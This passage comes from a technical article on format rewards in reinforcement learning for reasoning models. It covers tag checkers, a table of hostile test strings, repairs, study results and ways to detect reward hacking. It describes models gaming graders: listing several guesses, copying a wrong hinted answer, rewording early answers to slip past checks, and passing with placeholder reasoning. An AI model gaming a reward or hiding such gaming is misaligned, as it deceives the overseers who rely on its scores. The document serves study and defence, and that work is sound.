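The checker allows no text outside the two sections except spaces and line breaks. The reward is gated, so correct layout earns nothing without a right answer, and the answer check receives only the text that the parser returns. *Saliency-R1* (2025), which trains models on images, requires exactly one thinking section and one answer section, with no nesting, truncation or duplication, because a malformed response would break the software that reads it. Unlike the checker above, it gives half the format reward for meeting these requirements alone.

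Designers need to be as careful with the comparison as with the parsing. A correct maths answer can be written in several forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, so designers often replace the exact comparison with a library that recognises equivalent expressions. If that library searches its input for an answer, the code has a second extractor again. The library should parse the whole answer section as one expression and fail if it can't.

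### Eleven hostile strings

The table shows the checker's results for responses to "How much is 5+4?", where the reference answer is 9. In the last row, the prompt already supplies the opening think tag.

| Response | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `‹think›‹/think›<answer>9</answer>` | Thinking section blank | 0 |
| `‹think›‹/think›‹/think›<answer>9</answer>` | Third tag out of turn | 0 |
| `</answer><answer>‹/think›‹think›` | First tag out of turn | 0 |
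| `5 plus 4 is 9. ‹think›9‹/think›<answer>9</answer>` | Text before the first tag | 0 |
| `‹think›Hm.‹/think›5 plus 4 is 9.<answer>9</answer>` | Text between the sections | 0 |
| `‹think›Hm.‹/think›<answer>8</answer><answer>9</answer>` | Fifth tag not allowed | 0 |
| `‹think›Hm.‹/think›<answer>8<answer>9</answer></answer>` | Fourth tag out of turn | 0 |
| `‹think›Try <answer>9</answer>‹/think›<answer>8</answer>` | Second tag out of turn | 0 |
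| `‹think›Hm.‹/think›<answer>7, 8, 9</answer>` | Layout passes, answer doesn't equal 9 | 0 |
| `‹think›reasoning process here‹/think›<answer>9</answer>` | Layout and answer pass | 1 |
| `‹/think›<answer>9</answer>` | Thinking section blank | 0 |

The format pattern from maxent-grpo would accept nine of the eleven if the code applied it with `search`. It would reject only the reversed tags and the last row.

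The checker also rejects an honest response that mentions an answer tag while planning, just as it rejects the eighth row. A designer can avoid this by treating everything in the thinking section as ordinary text until the closing think tag. The eighth row would then pass the layout check but still earn no reward, because the code would grade the 8. However, other software might search the whole response and show users the 9 from the thinking section.

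An invisible end-of-text marker can also cause false rejections. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a maths prompt that requires the model to finish with such a marker, and its format reward penalises extra text after the tags. If decoding leaves the marker in the response, a checker like the one above would count it as trailing text and reject every response. The code should remove the marker before parsing.

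### What no tag rule can exclude

By construction, the checker rejects missing, reversed, repeated, nested and stray tags, as well as blank sections and text outside the tags. The validator and extractor share a single parse, so their results can't conflict. But the tenth string, which contains the placeholder copied from the template, still earns full reward.

Adding more tag rules wouldn't ensure that the thinking section contains real reasoning. Replacing that section in any passing response with other non-blank, tag-free text leaves the parsed answer unchanged, and therefore the reward too. The checker can't distinguish filler, a copy of the question or an immediately stated answer from a page of careful working. Training can favor reasoning only through its effect on accuracy.

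The training examples in *StructReward* (2026) all have exactly one thinking section with numbered steps, but this layout is "not treated as evidence of reasoning quality". It exists so that other code can find the steps and compare their intermediate results. *Mags-RL* (2026) adds a minimum count of five to one of its format checks to guard against empty or trivial reasoning, though a count can't distinguish reasoning from filler of the same size.

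Tag rules also can't limit the number of guesses inside a valid answer. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained a medical model on open questions with a format reward for exactly one pair of think tags. Their answer check only required the model's answer to contain the reference, so the model learned to put several answers in one box. A language model judge marked 25.2% of its answers correct after training, down from 43.2% before. Requiring an exact match would have removed the reward for these lists, but it would also have rejected correct medical terms worded slightly differently.

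The next table compares common repairs. A designer can combine them, but each new rule brings its own false rejections.

| Repair | Excludes | Still admits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require the pattern to cover the whole response | Text before or after the tags | Empty sections, repeated blocks | Responses whose opening tag is in the prompt |
| Require one character of thinking (`.+?`) | A thinking section with nothing in it, unless a second closing tag follows | A space, one word | Sections left empty on purpose |
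| Count each tag and check the order | Repeated, nested and reversed tags | Empty sections, text outside the tags | Reasoning that mentions a tag |
| Set a minimum length for thinking | Empty and one-word sections | Longer filler, a copied question | Short but sufficient reasoning |
| Ban phrases that reveal the answer | Known wordings | New wordings | Sound reasoning that ends with such a phrase |
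| Limit the length of the answer section | Long reasoning hidden there | Short hidden calculations | Long honest solutions |
| Require an exact answer | Lists of guesses | A lucky single guess | Equivalent answers in another form |
| Give no reward without the right layout | Answer reward for a broken layout | Filler before a right answer | Right answers with a small format error |
| Have a model judge the thinking | Filler that the judge recognises | Text written to please the judge | Good reasoning that the judge misreads |
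| Parse once for both jobs | Disagreement between validator and extractor | Filler, early answers | Reasoning that mentions a tag |

### When a strict format harms training

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how a strict format rule affects training in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They trained base models on maths with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, then tried a version that gave −1 to any response in the wrong format, such as one without a box around its final answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which followed instructions poorly at first, collapsed under the stricter reward, and its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B could already follow the format, but its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter later in training.

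With the simple reward, Llama's average score over several maths benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen's rose from 40.3% to 55.2%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a reward should keep answers checkable without imposing a rigid format, because a rigid format makes weak models lose reward for correct exploration.

Their result depends on the penalty as well as the rule. The table compares the penalty with a product gate and with the reward in *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model. I assume that the −1 penalty replaces the answer reward.

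| Response | Penalty of −1 | *Magistral* | Product gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right answer, wrong format | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose only one of eight responses boxes its answer, and that answer is wrong, while three of the other seven responses are right. Under the penalty, GRPO gives the boxed wrong answer an advantage of +2.65 and each right answer −0.38, so training reinforces the wrong answer and discourages the right ones. Under the product gate, all eight responses score 0, so the model learns nothing from the three right answers but isn't trained to avoid them.

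*Magistral*'s rule is at least as strict. A response must begin with an opening think tag, contain exactly one pair of think tags and, for maths, give a boxed answer after them. Otherwise it scores 0 and the code doesn't grade the answer. The rule also favours the boxed wrong answer in the example, yet the model improved by nearly 50% on AIME 2024.

Several differences could explain this. Mistral's starting model was much stronger than Llama-3.1-8B and probably learned the layout easily. Mistral's training method divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch instead of the group's, which usually keeps the effect of the 0.1 small. Mistral also removed problems that a model never solved in 16 attempts, which makes groups with no right answer rarer. Training can therefore succeed under the strict rule, though the comparison can't isolate any harm the rule did. The rule also doesn't require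 any text between the think tags, so an empty thinking section would pass.

### Smaller costs and misleading ones

In other comparisons, a format reward had little effect on accuracy. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues removed theirs, accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions went from 39.34% to 39.56%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained search models with and without a format term, using three random seeds. The runs with the term scored higher on two seeds, but the highest overall score came from the run without it on the third. On one of the seeds where the term helped, valid answers rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, but exact matches rose by only 0.9 points.

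A bachelor's thesis from Groningen seems to show a much larger cost. Pradipta, in *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K questions with three rewards, running each five times:

| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answer and format | 48.4% |
| Also length and repetition | 22.8% |
| Also length, repetition and step markers | 29.9% |

All three reward functions gave zero reward to a response in the wrong format, and all three sets of models learned the tags almost perfectly. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra reward terms, not of stricter tag rules. Pradipta argues that the extra terms pulled training in conflicting directions.

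The length term may have caused much of the harm. For a wrong answer, it rises from −0.9 for a very short response to −0.1 at the length limit. With a weight of 0.1, the difference is only 0.08 points, but GRPO scales it up when every answer in a group is wrong, which favours longer wrong answers. Pradipta observed models writing long responses with little content, and training collapsed in three of the five runs that used the length and repetition terms.

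The step-marker term rewarded phrases such as "Step 1:" and "First,". Nearly all responses from models trained with it had such markers, compared with 64.9% under the simplest reward, which gave nothing extra for them. The thesis also reports that, in every setting, about half the responses with markers were correct. That can't be true where nearly every response has markers and only 29.9% of responses are correct, unless the figures leave out some runs.

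Training can also tie a model's ability to one answer format. The next table gives results from *Single Answer Is Not Enough* for models that all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A judge model graded the short answers and lists.

| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| AlphaMed, reinforcement learning on multiple choice | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
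| Taveekitworachai and colleagues, reinforcement learning on multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Supervised training on lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |

AlphaMed, an existing medical model, lost most of its ability to give short answers. The third model kept that ability despite learning from the same data by reinforcement learning, and supervised training on lists produced the narrowest model. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model brittle. AlphaMed trained for about twice as many steps and had no format reward, but neither difference clearly explains its results, because varying them had little effect in the researchers' own runs.

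Sometimes a low score reflects only the answer's format. In *RLAR* (2026), three models trained with learned reward models scored 0.00 on GSM8K because they put every answer in a box when the instructions asked for a different marker. The paper calls this format hacking, but that score doesn't measure the models' arithmetic. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* found a milder case in which a strict parser missed correct answers that the model had put in the wrong tag.

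### Other ways to teach the layout

A gated reward works only if the model sometimes gets both the format and the answer right. If a model uses the format in 5% of its responses and 40% of those are correct, only 2% of responses earn the reward, and about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one that does. If it uses the format 80% of the time with the same accuracy, that share rises to about 95%. So a designer can often avoid needing a format bonus by making the format common before reinforcement learning starts.

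The easiest fix is to supply the opening think tag in the prompt. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5 base models and used no format reward. Its code took the text between the answer tags and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The untrained models already followed the layout often, and the answer reward quickly made them follow it more often. The 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek's comparable model on three benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps.

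Such a minimal reward still leaves some room for reward hacking, although Hu and colleagues say it leaves none. A model could close the thinking section at once and guess, and a correct guess would earn 1. Guesses were less likely to succeed on their data, which excluded multiple-choice questions, and their models' responses grew longer during training. Supplying the tag does rule out the Med-RLVR model's exploit of reasoning before the tag.

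A short phase of supervised training on worked examples can also teach the layout. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) used one because about 20% of the base model's responses broke the required format. Since most responses already followed the format, reinforcement learning could probably have taught it alone, although the supervised phase may have reduced the number of training steps needed. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of research agents, found that about half the papers it compared skipped this phase. The rest reported steadier early training and faster learning of the format.

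The examples teach more than the layout, however. Zeng and colleagues first trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 15,000 short solutions. It started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy but ended with lower accuracy than the model without this phase, and it checked its work less often. More supervised steps made the effect worse. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) saw a similar loss with a model for video questions, even though its examples included written reasoning:

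| Training | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| Supervised phase, then reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

These results are stronger evidence against long supervised phases and poor examples than against teaching the tags. A supervised phase also does not prevent later gaming. Wang and colleagues' translation model had one and still stopped reasoning.

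The remaining option is to leave out the format reward and rely on the task to enforce the layout, as He and colleagues did in a task where malformed actions already ended the attempt. Training can still reward learning a format, because the extractor determines which answers count. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly from SimpleRL-Zoo, which used no format reward. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, 26.6% of the base models' readable answers came with a box, compared with 58.3% after training.

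### Detecting what the rules miss

Measures of gaming are most useful when they are kept out of the reward. If they are included, a model could learn to evade them, as the Med-RLVR model did by rewording its early answers. Useful measures include the length of the thinking section, the share of thinking sections copied from the prompt, and the share that repeat the same text for different questions.

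Scoring with a second extractor is another such measure. Lyu scored saved responses twice, once with extractors from public code and once with an extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer with or without a box. The part of the improvement that appears only with the public extractors is a gain in format. On 500 science questions, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points with an extractor that read only boxes and 9.8 with the second extractor, so 20.8 points came from format.

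Across four pairs of 7B models, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain on three benchmarks. A separate check, in which language models read the responses, gave 77%. A 32B pair trained by another method showed almost no effect. The comparison needs only saved responses, so a developer can repeat it throughout training. If the gap between the two extractors' accuracies widens, the model is probably learning where to put its answers. The comparison won't reveal filler in the thinking section, because both extractors ignore that section's quality.

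Verma's book advises developers to check each part of the reward and to audit the model's behaviour when reward rises but test scores fall. It mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a graph of the total reward would have made the training look successful.

Reading responses can reveal exploits that no one has thought to measure. If an exploit appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If it appears in 1%, the sample must be about 300 for the same chance. Responses with above-average rewards deserve the most attention, because training reinforces them.

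*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more systematic audit of a coding model. Its developers looked for suspicious successes and for nearly identical solutions with different grades. They also checked groups with no successes to see whether the task was hard or the grader was broken. Comparing similar responses would expose many tag faults too, because if two responses give the same answer and only one earns reward, the difference must come from the layout or the extractor.

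A developer could also look for gaming in the model's internal activity. A small 2026 experiment tested this with a 0.5B Qwen model and an arithmetic grader deliberately built to accept both the right answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never found the fault. The experimenter then put the wrong but accepted number in the prompt as a hint, showed an example of copying it and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model copied the number every time and its true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%. Reading samples every hundred steps would have been too infrequent to catch this change as it happened.

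A probe trained on the model's activity separated copied answers from honest ones with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt classified every answer correctly. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe scored only 0.565.

The experimenter then required at least four lines of working, hoping that the model would learn to disguise the copying. The model almost never wrote false working that ended in the hinted number, so training had almost nothing to reinforce and the model didn't learn the disguise. Its true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment covered only one small model, one task and one run of each setting. Empty thinking sections and repeated tags are as easy to find in the text as the copied number was, so a probe would add little to detecting them.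 A probe might help more with detecting an early answer in new words, but this experiment produced no exploit that was hard to see in the output.
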